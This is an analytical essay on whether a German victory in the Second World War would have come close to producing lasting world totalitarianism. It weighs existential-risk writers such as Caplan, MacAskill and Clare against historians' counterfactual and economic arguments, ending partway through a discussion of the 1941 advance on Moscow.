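# A Nazi victory in the Second World War as a near miss for lasting totalitarian rule

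## What the argument says and who makes it

Some writers on the long-term future of humanity cite the Second World War as evidence that a tyranny could one day rule the world and never fall. They argue that Nazi Germany might have won the war and, if it had, might have gone on to dominate the world. With no rivals left, the regime might then have ruled for centuries. On this view, humanity has already come close to permanent tyranny once and could do so again. The argument belongs to the literature on existential risk, the risk of events that would wipe out humanity or ruin its prospects for good. Those who discuss it there are mostly economists and philosophers, not historians of the war.

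### The terms and the steps

A totalitarian regime is a dictatorship that demands the population's complete subservience to the state and enforces it with an official ideology, surveillance and terror. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) adopts the historian Richard Pipes's list of totalitarianism's features: an all-embracing ideology, a single party under a leader, police terror, party control of communications and the armed forces, and central command of the economy. Caplan explains these features by the regimes' aim of remaking human nature. He argues that most people do not want to change, so the rulers needed threats, which they made credible by carrying them out on a massive scale. Ordinary authoritarian rule has no such aim and is, in his view, more common and more durable.

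By that standard, Nazi Germany is a slightly awkward example. Caplan, following Hannah Arendt, holds that it became totalitarian gradually, and that the state tried to control nearly every area of life only in the last years of the war. In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, he narrowed this to roughly the last year. A Germany that won in 1940 or 1941 would have been a murderous dictatorship but, by Caplan's dating, not yet fully totalitarian.

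Stable totalitarianism is totalitarian rule over all or much of the world that lasts for many centuries or forever. Writers differ on how long it must last, but their thresholds are all far longer than the twelve years the Nazis ruled Germany. Caplan estimates the risk of a totalitarian world government that lasts a thousand years or more. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Stephen Clare's profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, refers to centuries or millennia in one passage and "many millennia" in another. It also counts the case of one large country that never escapes totalitarian rule.

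The philosopher William MacAskill's term "value lock-in" covers more than lasting totalitarian rule. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* quotes him as defining it as an event that makes one value system, or one set of value systems, persist for an extremely long time. Such an event doesn't require terror, a dictator, or even bad values. The economist Robin Hanson complained in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the term mixes two very different processes. Only one of them, in which an immortal power with fixed values takes over the world, resembles a Nazi empire.

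A near miss is a disaster that did not happen but would have if events had gone differently in some small and plausible way. Calling something a near miss is therefore a counterfactual claim, a claim about what would have happened if some past event had gone differently.

The war was a near miss for stable totalitarianism only if Germany could have won in Europe, extended that victory into rule over most or all of the world, and made that rule last. Each step depends on the one before, so the chance of all three is the chance of victory, times the chance of world rule given victory, times the chance of permanence given world rule. To take invented figures, a one-in-three chance of victory followed by two one-in-ten chances gives one in three hundred. Someone can therefore think the war was very close and still think the world was never near lasting tyranny.

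The bluntest version of the argument comes from a comment on the rationality forum LessWrong, under the 2009 post *Our society lacks good self-preservation mechanisms*. A sceptic had objected that if catastrophes on this scale were likely, history should contain many near misses, and it contains none. One participant replied with a list of near misses that included Germany's defeat, arguing that Hitler had lost only through silly mistakes and that his victory could plausibly have led to a totalitarian state across Eurasia, which may have been stable. Even this participant did not claim that the state would have extended beyond Eurasia or that it would certainly have lasted. Another critic in the thread objected that "Hitler could have won" and Hitler founding a regime that outlasts the rest of human history are "two very different claims". The published writers are more careful than the forum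 comment, and they differ from it and from one another in which steps of the argument they use.

### Caplan's question

Caplan starts from the comforting fact that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. He asks whether their short duration was "inherent or accidental", a "deep question" he had already posted in a preview of the chapter on Econlib (2005). If such regimes are short-lived by nature, they probably do not belong among global catastrophic risks. But if they ended early by chance, later tyrants could learn from their failures, and totalitarianism becomes one of the most important risks to prevent early.

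Caplan admits that the sample is tiny, and he counts the fall of the Soviet bloc as a single data point because it was so interconnected. But he thinks most of the evidence favours accident, and he calls Nazi Germany the clearest case. Only "crushing military defeat" removed the Nazis, and once Hitler was dictator he faced no serious opposition at home. Caplan says the pressure on Hitler, particularly from the generals, was for a less aggressive policy, so popular pressure did not push him into a war he could not win.

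So Caplan's counterfactual is a Hitler who picks fewer fights, not one who wins the war. He thinks this Hitler would very probably have stayed dictator for life, and that Germany would sooner or later have had to find him a successor. Caplan imagines this Germany surrounded by free countries in the middle of Europe, and does not suggest that it would have ruled the world.

Caplan comes nearest to the forum's version when he writes that Hitler "ensured his own defeat by declaring war on the United States", but he offers that decision as an example of how totalitarian states typically behave. They concentrate power, so one man's quirks decide the fate of millions, and they frighten people out of passing on bad news. His other example is Stalin's refusal to believe that Germany was about to invade. If he is right, blunders of this kind are partly built into the system, so a regime that loses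 because of them has not simply been unlucky, and Hitler's declaration of war belongs on the "inherent" side of Caplan's own question. He warns against pushing the point too far, since totalitarian methods worked well for goals that brute mobilisation could reach, such as the Soviet atomic bomb.

The 2018 interview supports the same view. In it, Caplan says such regimes fail mainly because free countries exist alongside them. People can see that life is better elsewhere, the free countries grow and gain a military edge, and the regime's leaders lose faith in their own system. Without free countries, totalitarian rule might last a thousand years, or ten thousand. If he is right, defeat by outsiders is a normal way for a totalitarian state to end. But Germany fits this explanation badly. It fell after twelve years, too soon for slow stagnation to have weakened it much, and one of the powers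 that defeated it was Stalin's Soviet Union. The German case can therefore support either answer to Caplan's question, depending on how one interprets the defeat.

A German victory does not come up in the interview. Caplan's boldest counterfactual is about Stalin, who he says had a programme to make himself immortal. Caplan gives an 80 per cent chance that Stalin would still be ruling the Soviet Union if the programme had worked.

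Caplan also does not expect a world tyranny to arrive by conquest. In a footnote he answers the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had suggested that a country with a technological breakthrough might subjugate the rest. Caplan replies that major moves towards world government will happen "either democratically or not at all", because no country could keep a breakthrough to itself for long enough. His model is the European Union, which brought old enemies perhaps halfway to a common government without a war. He fears that a world government founded peacefully in this way could later turn totalitarian, which is close to the opposite of a German conquest of the world.

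### MacAskill's two uses of the case

The fourth chapter of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) is about value lock-in. It opens in ancient China, when Confucians, Mohists, Legalists and others competed for influence before the empire settled on an orthodoxy. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), MacAskill compares that period with the present, in which many moral worldviews compete and none has yet won, but new technology could end the competition. In an endnote, he credits Caplan, and forthcoming work by Belfield, with the worry that future technology could make totalitarianism last much longer.

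The evidence he cites on Nazism in that chapter's notes is about its appeal. He cites Hart, who judged it lucky that the Germans did not exploit Nazi sympathies in the United States more skilfully. He also cites Kershaw, Pugh and others on Lord Rothermere, co-founder of the *Daily Mail*, who met Hitler several times, praised the British fascists in print in January 1934 and was still writing to Hitler admiringly in June 1939. The newspaper sold about 1.6 million copies a day in 1937. In the notes, he cites no historian on whether Germany could have won the war. The notes support a separate possibility, that fascism might have spread further by persuasion, which could be true even if Germany had no chance of winning militarily.

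MacAskill put the military counterfactual most plainly in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Will MacAskill* (2022). Patel asked whether the accidents of moral history should make people doubt modern Western values. MacAskill agreed, and said that if the Nazis had won, people today would be congratulating themselves on the disappearance of the Jews as moral progress. He called this "a terrifying thought". He argued for moral humility: present values could easily have been different, so nobody should treat them as finished or try to fix them in place. He thought good arguments influence moral change, though only weakly, so it is not a random walk. He also judged today's values better than those a rerun of history would probably produce.

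The notes to his chapter on the abolition of slavery also give eleven million as the best estimate of the number of forced labourers the Nazis used in the war. Most sources take about three quarters of them to have been civilians. A modern industrial state had brought back forced labour on an enormous scale, a century after the British abolished slavery.

This use of the Nazi case does not require permanence, but it requires more than a Nazi victory. The "we" in MacAskill's example refers to a British philosopher and an American podcaster talking in 2022. For them to hold Nazi views, Nazi values would have had to reach both their countries and survive for some 77 years after 1945. MacAskill makes this large claim about conquest or influence in passing. A weaker version would serve his purpose almost as well. Even if only people in a German-ruled Europe had come to regard the Holocaust as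 progress, their satisfaction would not have been evidence that they were right.

MacAskill also uses twentieth-century history to illustrate lock-in, and his example in the interview is communism. Patel asked whether Marx would still count as influential in the far future, given that communism lasted less than a century. MacAskill answered that it could have gone differently, in "not such a wildly different history". In his scenario, communism wins the contest of ideas, a world government forms around it, and then anti-ageing treatments, genetic enhancement, cloning or artificial intelligence allow that government to keep society the same for ever. One could tell the same story about fascism. The permanence would still come from technologies that nobody had in 1945, so the victors would have had to keep both their power and their values until somebody invented them.

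MacAskill's 2025 work bases the argument on those technologies. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, his paper for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out mechanisms by which choices made this century could have lasting effects. His summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, includes among them people who live indefinitely, values that pass perfectly from one generation to the next, and people who edit their own beliefs so that they can never change their minds. Whether these mechanisms would work does not depend on how close Germany came to winning.

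### From proof of principle to "not even close"

80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, has published two quite different versions of its profile on the problem. The earlier one, written by Benjamin Hilton in 2022, mostly summarizes Caplan. The main text mentions the war once, as an example of foreign powers bringing down a totalitarian regime. A note quotes at length from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord calls the regimes of Hitler and Stalin a "proof of principle" because each grew into an imperial superpower while keeping extreme control over its own citizens. But Ord finds it unclear whether either man aimed to control the entire world, or had the technical and social means to build a regime that would truly last.

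Clare's profile replaced Hilton's in 2024, and 80,000 Hours has since revised it. Clare gives conditions much like the ones above. A totalitarian regime has to emerge, dominate at least a substantial part of the world, and entrench itself indefinitely. He writes that totalitarian states have dreamed of such dominance, but none "has even come close". He does credit Hitler with the ambition, and says Hitler wanted the European "heartland" for the resources and territory that he thought world domination required. A footnote quotes Joseph Goebbels's diary for 8 May 1943, in which Hitler is sure that mastery of Europe will lead to leadership of the world. But that entry dates from three months after the German surrender at Stalingrad, and is better evidence of what Hitler wanted than of what he could do. Clare concludes that Hitler "didn't get far", and compares him with the Mongols, who ruled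 about 30 per cent of the world's people, the British Empire, with about a quarter, and the communist states of the mid-1980s, with about a third.

The low German figure does not settle the matter alone, because those comparisons measure what each empire actually held, and a near miss depends on what it would have held after a small change. Clare's list still counts somewhat against the argument, since powers that got much further than Germany did not go on to rule the world, and none of them became permanent. Clare bases his concern on technology, above all on AI systems that could watch a population, fight wars and keep pursuing a dictator's aims after his death. He puts the risk over the next century well below 1 per cent, and his reasoning would hold even if Germany had been certain to lose.

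### What a near miss can show

If the war really was a near miss, in which a small and plausible change would have led to lasting totalitarian rule, then no law of politics or economics ruled out that outcome, and anyone who thought it impossible was wrong. This is nearly enough for Caplan's purpose, because one regime that would have lasted much longer but for an avoidable war is a counterexample to the view that totalitarian states are always short-lived.

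It is much harder to get from a near miss to a probability. Whatever one thinks of his reading of history, the LessWrong sceptic reasoned soundly that narrow escapes should be common where disasters are likely, so escapes are evidence about risk. The strength of that evidence depends on how reliably anyone can recognise a narrow escape. The chance of at least one close call with world tyranny in a given century is about 63 per cent if such calls come once a century on average, and just under 10 per cent if they come once in a thousand years. A close call in the twentieth century, if it were certain, would therefore favour the higher rate over the lower by between six and seven to one.

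But people observe only the war itself and judge afterwards whether it was a close call. Suppose they would call a war close half the time even when its outcome was never in doubt. The chance that they call it close is then about 82 per cent on the gloomy guess and 55 per cent on the hopeful one, so their judgement favours the gloomy guess by only about three to two. These figures are made up, but such mistakes do weaken the evidence, which is why historians' disagreement over how close the war was matters to the argument. Even a confirmed series of close calls would not establish the rate of disasters, because something might reliably prevent them at the last stage. A rate from the 1940s also applies to later centuries only to the extent that the conditions behind it persist.

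The size and number of the changes matter too. Caplan's less aggressive Hitler is a large change because it removes the war altogether. The forum's Hitler, who fights the same war with fewer mistakes, seems a smaller change, but its size depends on how many mistakes he has to avoid. If Germany needed one piece of luck to win in Europe, another to reach the Americas and another to replace Hitler with an equally committed heir, then it was three pieces of luck away from lasting world rule, even if it very nearly had the first.

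## The case that Germany could have won

Historians who think Germany could have won argue that a handful of decisions in 1940 and 1941 could have gone differently, and that superior resources helped Germany's enemies only if they chose to keep fighting. Their case therefore does not require Germany to have been the stronger side.

### How to judge a what-if

The change in a counterfactual should be small, and it should have been an option for people at the time. Whoever proposes it also has to consider how the enemy would have responded, because a Germany that fights better against an enemy that never adapts will win too easily. In a discussion broadcast by the Hoover Institution (2024), the historian Stephen Kotkin used the term "miracle counterfactuals" for those that ignore plausibility, such as Napoleon having a B-52 bomber at Waterloo.

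Niall Ferguson, who edited the essay collection *Virtual History* (1997), has a stricter rule. He told Griffiths (1997) in *The virtual past master*, an interview, that historians should treat as probable only alternatives that contemporaries "actually considered", and should show this from documents of the time. People in the past did not know how events would end, so the futures they hoped for or feared help to explain what they did. Whiki's *Ferguson 1999*, a reader's notes on the book, records a second argument, that asking what caused an event requires imagining the same situation without the supposed cause.

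Richard J. Evans, a historian of Nazi Germany, rejects most of this in *Altered Pasts*. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes his objections in *What If Counterfactuals Never Existed?*. Evans says there is little or no evidence about things that did not happen, and that counterfactual stories give politicians an imaginary power to overturn "massive historical forces". He also says historians usually find so many causes for an event that it would have happened even without one of them. If Germany had five reasons to lose, each sufficient on its own, it would still have lost after correcting one mistake.

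Sunstein replies that any historian who names a cause is making a claim about what would have happened without it, and that Evans, a leading critic of counterfactual history, does this too. Evans argues, for example, that if Britain had made peace in 1940, Germany would have attacked it later anyway, "with vastly greater chances of success".

Evans also objects that long-range speculation skips too many steps. Caplan enjoys counterfactual history, but he accepts a similar limit in a post on Econlib (2015). He is confident that if Julius Caesar had survived 44 BC, he would have ruled for another five or ten years, but he writes "Beats me" on whether the Roman Empire would then have lasted longer or shorter. By that standard, historians can sensibly discuss who might have ruled Europe in 1950 but not in 2950.

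Historians' own theories also influence which near misses they accept. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow studied how professional observers of world politics reacted to near-miss scenarios. Experts who were committed to a general law of politics and liked settled explanations were more likely to reject scenarios that could have changed an outcome they thought they had already explained.

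Their experiments also revealed the opposite danger, that imagining specific scenarios can inflate the probability people give to an outcome. Experts on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave war a higher total probability when they judged specific violent scenarios separately than when they judged war as a whole, so their chances for peace and war could add up to more than 100 per cent. To use invented figures, a historian might put the chance of a German victory at 10 per cent, then consider six ways it could have happened, give each 5 per cent, and arrive at 30. Anyone who goes through the war one turning point at a time risks the same error.

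### France, May 1940

The fall of France shows that the side that was weaker on paper could win. In *Strange Victory* (2000), the historian Ernest May argues that France and its allies had more trained men, more guns, and more and better tanks than Germany. They lost, in his view, because their commanders expected the main attack in Belgium and sent their best forces there. The Germans sent most of their armour through the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills further south, and on 13 May crossed the river Meuse at Sedan. May blames the French high command for failing to use the intelligence it had.

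The German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser reaches a similar conclusion in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (1995). He counts about 2,400 German tanks against about 4,200 Allied ones, and denies that Germany had prepared a strategy of lightning war. Many German generals thought the Ardennes plan reckless. The armoured columns got stuck in an enormous traffic jam in the hills, where Allied bombers could have done terrible damage. After Sedan, commanders such as Heinz Guderian raced for the Channel faster than their superiors wanted.

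Small changes by the Allies, such as keeping a strong reserve behind Sedan or bombing the traffic jam, might have stopped the offensive and left Germany in the long war its generals feared. So if May and Frieser are right, Germany had already been very lucky by June 1940, and a rerun of that spring would more often have gone worse for Hitler than better.

Kotkin draws a different lesson from the French collapse. He says a country wins "if the other side decides to give up", regardless of how the two sides compare in men and machines. He thinks France had as good an army as Germany and better intelligence, but that its elites were ready to abandon the republic. His view of French intelligence fits poorly with May's account.

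### The British War Cabinet, 26–28 May 1940

Britain might have given up too. In late May its army was retreating to Dunkirk, and nobody knew how many men the navy could bring home. The five members of the War Cabinet spent three days debating whether to find out what terms Hitler would offer. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wanted to approach him through Mussolini, whose country had not yet entered the war. Halifax thought Britain should consider any terms that preserved its independence, though he was not proposing surrender.

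Winston Churchill, who had been prime minister for barely two weeks, argued that opening talks would destroy the country's will to fight, and that Britain would get no worse terms if it fought on and lost. The two Labour members supported him. Neville Chamberlain, his predecessor, wavered before siding with him. On 28 May the ministers outside the War Cabinet also backed Churchill enthusiastically, and Halifax's proposal failed.

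In *Five Days in London* (1999), John Lukacs argues that Hitler was never closer to winning his war than in those days. Britain could not defeat Germany alone, he argues, but it could have lost the war by starting to negotiate. Ian Kershaw gives Churchill a little less of the credit in *Fateful Choices* (2007), his study of ten decisions made in 1940 and 1941. He says the five men reasoned through the decision together, and that Chamberlain's support mattered a great deal. But both historians treat a British approach to Hitler as a real possibility, and it easily passes Ferguson's test, since the minutes record ministers discussing it.

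Ferguson prefers a more dramatic version. In the Hoover Institution discussion, he supposed that the car that hit Churchill in New York in 1931 had killed him. Ferguson said Halifax would then probably have become prime minister in 1940, and nobody but Churchill could have rallied the country after Dunkirk. Kotkin thought a lesser opponent of appeasement might have been good enough, though he admitted he could not know. Churchill's death in 1931 is a tiny change to history, but it breaks Ferguson's own rule, because an accident is not an option that anyone was considering at the time. It also leaves nine years for other things to change.

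Even if Halifax had prevailed, talks might have failed because Hitler asked for too much, and the attempt could have damaged British morale. If they had succeeded, Germany would have been free to turn east without a British blockade or bombing, and the United States would have lost its best base for a later landing in Europe. The historian John Charmley argued in 1993 that a compromise would have saved the British Empire while Germany and the Soviet Union fought each other to a standstill. Evans, as Sunstein reports, thinks Germany would have attacked Britain again later. A settlement would have given Hitler victory in the west, perhaps only for a few years, but he would still have had to defeat the Soviet Union.

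### The Battle of Britain

Britain would not negotiate, so Hitler had to find a way to force it out of the war. From July to October 1940 the German air force, the Luftwaffe, tried to win control of the air over southern England, which both sides thought necessary for an invasion. According to a popular account, it was close to success while it was bombing airfields, but lost its chance by switching to London in early September. Fagan, Horwood and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrapping the Battle of Britain*, tried to quantify that claim.

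The researchers started from a record of each day's fighting, including British pilot losses and the main German target. Bootstrapping treats those days as a sample of how a day's fighting could have gone. A computer assembles a whole campaign by picking days at random from the record, allowing repeats, and does this 10,000 times. To model a different German strategy, the researchers changed the odds of picking each kind of day. For a campaign without the switch to London, they left out the London phase and extended the previous phase, with its growing focus on airfields, to 6 October.

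They then calculated how many pilots the RAF's Fighter Command would have had on each day of a simulated campaign:

pilots on day *t* = starting pilots + (0.85 × 11 × *t*) − pilots lost

Training supplied about 11 new pilots a day. The factor of 0.85 reflects the higher losses among novices. One squadron lost 33 per cent of its novices within a month, compared with 22 per cent of its experienced pilots. Germany wins a simulated campaign if the total stays below a threshold for about ten days around a decision to invade. Those decisions had to fit the few dates when the tides suited the invasion barges.

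Nobody knows the right threshold, so the researchers imagined three historians who give Britain a 50, 84 or 97.7 per cent chance of winning the battle as it was fought, and found the threshold that produces each figure. They then kept those thresholds and changed the German strategy. The table shows the resulting chance of a British victory.

| German strategy | Historian who starts at 50% | Historian who starts at 84% | Historian who starts at 97.7% |
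|---|---|---|---|
| No switch to London | 9.1% | 31.2% | 63.7% |
| Far more attacks on airfields, none on London | 1.1% | 9.0% | 33.6% |
| Campaign starts three weeks earlier | 0.3% | 3.8% | 18.0% |
| Earlier start and no switch to London | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Earlier start and far more attacks on airfields | almost nil | 0.01% | 0.4% |

According to the University of York's press release, the most confident historian would put Britain's chance of winning the battle at 34 per cent if Germany had both started earlier and attacked airfields. In the paper, 34 per cent is the chance if Germany had attacked airfields without starting earlier, and the chance with both changes is 0.4 per cent.

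These swings are less impressive than they look. The three thresholds are about 1,438, 1,383 and 1,329 pilots, so only about 109 pilots separate an even chance from near certainty. The method treats each day as independent of the others, so good and bad days largely cancel out and the simulated campaigns end with similar pilot numbers. A modest rise in losses can then push nearly all of them below the threshold. All three thresholds are also higher than the 1,259 pilots Fighter Command had on 6 July, so Germany can "win" against a force larger than the one that started the battle. The threshold represents what might have persuaded Hitler to invade, not the destruction of Fighter Command. One reader quoted by Legion Magazine complained that the study ignored the RAF's growth during the battle and Germany's faster losses. Niall MacKay, who co-wrote the paper, answered that the battle was mainly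 a test case for the method.

Fagan and colleagues doubt the strategies that do Britain the most harm. An earlier start was hardly possible, because the Luftwaffe was fighting in France for most of June and lost 1,428 aircraft in that campaign, about half its operational strength. More effective attacks on airfields would have required much better intelligence, since the Germans sometimes mistook other airfields for Fighter Command's. Avoiding London is the smallest of the changes, but the Luftwaffe believed at the time that the RAF had already withdrawn north of the Thames and that only an attack on London would draw British fighters into battle. The simulation also cannot show how the British would have responded to heavier losses. They had many fighters stationed elsewhere in the country and factories building about 400 a month. The historian Stephen Bungay says the Luftwaffe "never came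 close", and that the most it did to the vital control stations in the south-east was to close one, Biggin Hill, for a few hours.

Control of the air would not have been enough for an invasion. Fagan and colleagues think Germany could probably have achieved only a brief period of air superiority at best. An invasion would then have started a new air battle while slow barges tried to cross the Channel against the Royal Navy. Historians disagree over how much credit each service deserves for deterring the attempt, but Christina Goulter, Andrew Gordon and Gary Sheffield insist that the air force, navy and army did it together. In a 1974 war game at the Royal Military Academy Sandhurst, the German troops got ashore but lost once the navy had cut off their supplies. A better air campaign might therefore have led Hitler to attempt an invasion, but the invasion probably would not have conquered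 Britain. The air campaign might instead have frightened the government into a settlement, but Fagan and colleagues discount this too, because the months of night bombing that followed the actual campaign did not break British morale.

### Hitler's declaration of war on the United States

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, and the next day the United States declared war on Japan alone. Hitler declared war on the United States on 11 December. Germany's treaty with Japan did not require him to, since Japan had struck first.

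In *Hitler's American Gamble* (2021), a study of the days between Pearl Harbor and Germany's declaration of war on the United States, Brendan Simms and Charlie Laderman argue that the Americans might well have concentrated on the Pacific if Hitler had not declared war. Washington held back supplies meant for Britain and the Soviet Union, and Roosevelt could not be sure that Congress would agree to a second war in Europe until Hitler's declaration settled the matter. Simms and Laderman see the declaration as a calculated risk. Hitler thought war with America was coming anyway, and he wanted Japan to keep the Americans busy while he finished the war in Europe. Kershaw explains Hitler's reasoning in much the same way, but he doubts that the United States would have stayed out for long even if Hitler had not declared war. American and German vessels had been fighting in the Atlantic since the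 autumn.

Ferguson calls Hitler's declaration of war on the United States an unnecessary blunder. He says the Axis hardly ever wins once the United States is fully in the war, even in strategy games that players run a hundred times. Kotkin thinks that without the declaration, the Americans could have only sent supplies. But Hitler would still have been at war with Britain and with the Soviet Union, which had just begun to push his armies back from Moscow. He would have gained time, leading to a longer war and perhaps a better chance of a negotiated peace.

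None of these changes alone would have won Germany the whole war. A British settlement in 1940 would have come closest, because it would have removed an enemy, at least for a while. But the outcome would still have depended on the war against the Soviet Union.

### Overy on 1942

Richard Overy thinks the outcome was still open after the United States joined the war. In *Why the Allies Won* (1995), he writes that no rational person in early 1942 would have guessed how the war would end. Germany controlled most of Europe and much of the Soviet Union's industrial heartland, Japan was overrunning South-East Asia, and the Americans had only begun to build a large army. German submarines were sinking merchant ships at an alarming rate.

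Overy accepts that the Allies had greater resources, but argues that they still had to learn how to use them. After the disasters of 1941, the Red Army rebuilt its tank and air forces and changed how it fought. The British and Americans learned to defeat the submarines, partly with a few long-range aircraft that could patrol the mid-Atlantic. The Soviet Union made more tanks and heavy guns than Germany in 1943 from roughly a quarter as much steel, because it built a few simple designs in huge numbers while the German armed forces kept demanding changes and new models. Overy also gives weight to leadership, cooperation between the Allies, and their peoples' belief that their cause was just.

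His argument is strongest against the idea that industrial production alone would have won the war for the Allies, and weaker as evidence that Germany nearly won, because the Allies could have failed in 1942 or 1943 without Germany winning. If the German submarines had kept winning, the landings in France might have come years later or not at all. If the Red Army had failed to improve, the war in the east might have ended in stalemate. Either outcome would have left Hitler in control of much of Europe for longer, with the United States still at war with him and out of his reach.

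## The case that the Axis had little chance

Historians who favour a structural explanation of the war attribute its outcome to lasting conditions such as population, output and oil, not to single decisions or battles. They accept that Germany won astonishing victories early on, but argue that these could win the war only if they ended it quickly, and that Germany had no reliable way to make Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States stop fighting.

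### Output and population

According to the economic historian Mark Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, Britain, France and their partners, with their empires, had about 690 million people in 1938, against 259 million for Germany, Italy, Japan and their colonies, a ratio of 2.7 to 1. The Allies' lead in output was only 1.4 to 1, because many of their people lived in poor colonies. If one counts only the great powers' home territories, Britain and France had about half the Axis's population and 70 per cent of its output.

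Harrison counts conquered territory in two ways. He first uses the borders of 1942 and credits each side with what its territories had produced in 1938. By 1942 the Axis had taken lands with nearly 350 million people. Even with the Americans and Soviets included, the Allied lead shrinks to 1.9 to 1 in population and 1.3 to 1 in output. Without China, it falls to 1.2 to 1 in population and 1.1 to 1 in output.

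This is roughly how German and Japanese planners had hoped conquest would work, but it assumes that a conquered economy keeps producing as before. Occupied France's output fell from about $130 billion in 1941 to $93 billion in 1944, at 1990 prices. Germany extracted 30 to 40 per cent of national output from France, the Netherlands and Norway, but far less from the poor farming regions of the east. France supplied Germany with as much food as all the occupied Soviet territories did, although Germany had invaded the Soviet Union partly to get food.

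Harrison's second method therefore uses the great powers' actual output in each year and puts occupied France on the German side.

| Year | Allied output for each unit of Axis output | Soviet output for each unit of German output | Soviet soldiers for each German soldier in the east |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2.4 | 1.0 | – |
| 1939 | 2.3 | 1.0 | – |
| 1940 | 2.1 | 1.1 | – |
| 1941 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
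| 1942 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 1943 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 1944 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 1945 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

The first column includes the United States and the Soviet Union among the Allies from the start, although neither was at war with Germany before 1941.

Harrison argues that until the end of 1941 or early 1942, surprise, speed and better troops allowed Germany and Japan to beat richer opponents. At times they seemed close to complete success, and he does not conclude that the Allies were bound to win. He thinks the Axis victories ended mainly because of military failures and their enemies' unexpected will to resist, rather than a lack of industrial capacity. The war then became a contest of attrition, in which the richer side could survive mistakes and replace its losses. Between 1942 and 1944 the Allied great powers built about 184,000 tanks and self-propelled guns against the Axis's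 40,000, and 300,000 combat aircraft against 115,000. Harrison accepts Overy's point that resources do not win wars by themselves, but he thinks they decided this one once it became a long war.

The Soviet Union fits this account least well. Its output fell by about a third between 1940 and 1942, to roughly two thirds of Germany's. Poor countries under heavy attack had usually collapsed, as Russia did in the First World War and China did after Japan attacked it in 1937. Their factories switched to making weapons and had little to sell to the peasants, who then stopped sending food to the towns. Harrison writes that, by every precedent, the Soviet Union should have collapsed in 1941.

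The Soviet government moved 44 per cent of national output from civilian to military use in two years. Harrison attributes this to coercion, leadership, national feeling, central rationing and a system that prevented farmers from withholding food. He adds that Germany would have won in the east if it had devoted 60 per cent of its output to the war and the Soviet Union only 30. In 1942 both countries devoted a little over 60 per cent. On Harrison's ratios, a German defeat was very likely once the Soviet Union had survived, but the ratios do not explain why it survived.

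### Shortages and forced gambles

Adam Tooze makes a stronger claim in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), his economic history of Nazi Germany. According to his publisher, Penguin, Tooze argues that Hitler was never nearly strong enough to beat either Britain or the Soviet Union and never had a serious plan for defeating the United States.

Tooze's argument begins with rearmament. Military spending rose from 1 per cent of German output in 1933 to 10 per cent in 1935 and 20 per cent in 1938, according to *Hitler's American dream*, Times Higher Education's review of the book. Germany had to import much of its iron ore, oil, rubber and animal feed, and pay for them with exports. But steel and workers used for weapons could not produce exports, so rearmament used up the foreign currency it depended on. The government began subsidising exports in 1934, but the currency crisis remained chronic,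 according to The New York Sun's review, *On the Eve Of Destruction*.

By 1939, Tooze argues, Germany could not keep up its pace of rearmament, while Britain and France were rearming and could buy from the United States. Hitler expected to lose his lead, so waiting seemed more dangerous to him than fighting. Victory in the west in 1940 did not solve the problem, because the British blockade cut the continent off from overseas oil, grain and fodder. Hungry miners dug less coal, so Europe made less steel. Germany could get some of what it needed from Stalin, and the historian Robert Citino points out in the interview *Operation Barbarossa* that Soviet supply trains were still crossing the border just before the invasion. But this trade left Hitler dependent on a rival who could cut off the supplies at any time.

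If Tooze is right, some of Hitler's best-known "mistakes" were attempts to escape a bad position, and correcting them creates new problems. Germany would have faced better-armed enemies if it had waited until 1943 to start the war, and it would have depended on Soviet grain and oil to fight Britain if it had left the Soviet Union alone. A patient, well-supplied Nazi Germany would have been a bigger departure from history than a near miss allows.

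Some counterfactuals in which Germany wins would require a different regime. The military historian Jonathan Trigg, whom Dave Roos quotes in a History.com article, thinks Germany could easily have defeated the Soviet Union by offering the Soviet people an alternative to Stalin. But Hitler invaded to take their land, and German officials planned to feed the army and the home population by letting tens of millions of Soviet citizens starve. A government willing to befriend them would have had much less reason to invade.

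Tooze's argument has limits. The shortages resulted partly from the arms programme, and so from Hitler's own aims. They forced him to hurry only because he was already determined to build an empire by war. They also did not determine which gambles would succeed. The attack through the Ardennes worked despite being extremely risky. So a fair test of the near-miss claim is whether a different military decision could have brought victory with Hitler's aims and Germany's shortages unchanged.

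### Could the invasion of the Soviet Union have succeeded?

Hitler made such a decision in the summer of 1941. Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June, and by mid-July Army Group Centre, the strongest of its three army groups, had reached Smolensk on the road to Moscow. Most of the senior generals wanted to go on to the capital, but on 21 August Hitler ordered much of the army group's armour south towards Kiev and north towards Leningrad. The advance on Moscow did not resume in force until the beginning of October, shortly before rain turned the roads to mud.

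The American historian R. H. S. Stolfi argued in *Hitler's Panzers East* (1991) that the delay in attacking Moscow in 1941 cost Germany the war. In the chapter *German Casualties and Tank Losses*, he calculates what Army Group Centre would have had for an attack on 13 August. The German army had taken about 179,500 casualties on the whole eastern front by 2 August. It had expected 275,000 by the end of August and had the replacements ready. In late August the divisions of Heinz Guderian's panzer group still had about 80 per cent of their men. Stolfi estimates that about 1,157 of the army group's original 1,780 tanks would have been running, with another 356 under repair. He thinks Moscow would have fallen by about 28 August.

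Stolfi's tank figure is somewhat optimistic because he assumes that 65 per cent of the tanks were fit to fight. On 4 August, Guderian and Hermann Hoth, who commanded the army group's two panzer groups, estimated their strength for the next offensive at 50 and 60 per cent. Stolfi argues that they would have had more tanks ready if Hitler had told them earlier to prepare for Moscow. At 55 per cent, the army group would have had about 980 tanks, still a formidable force.

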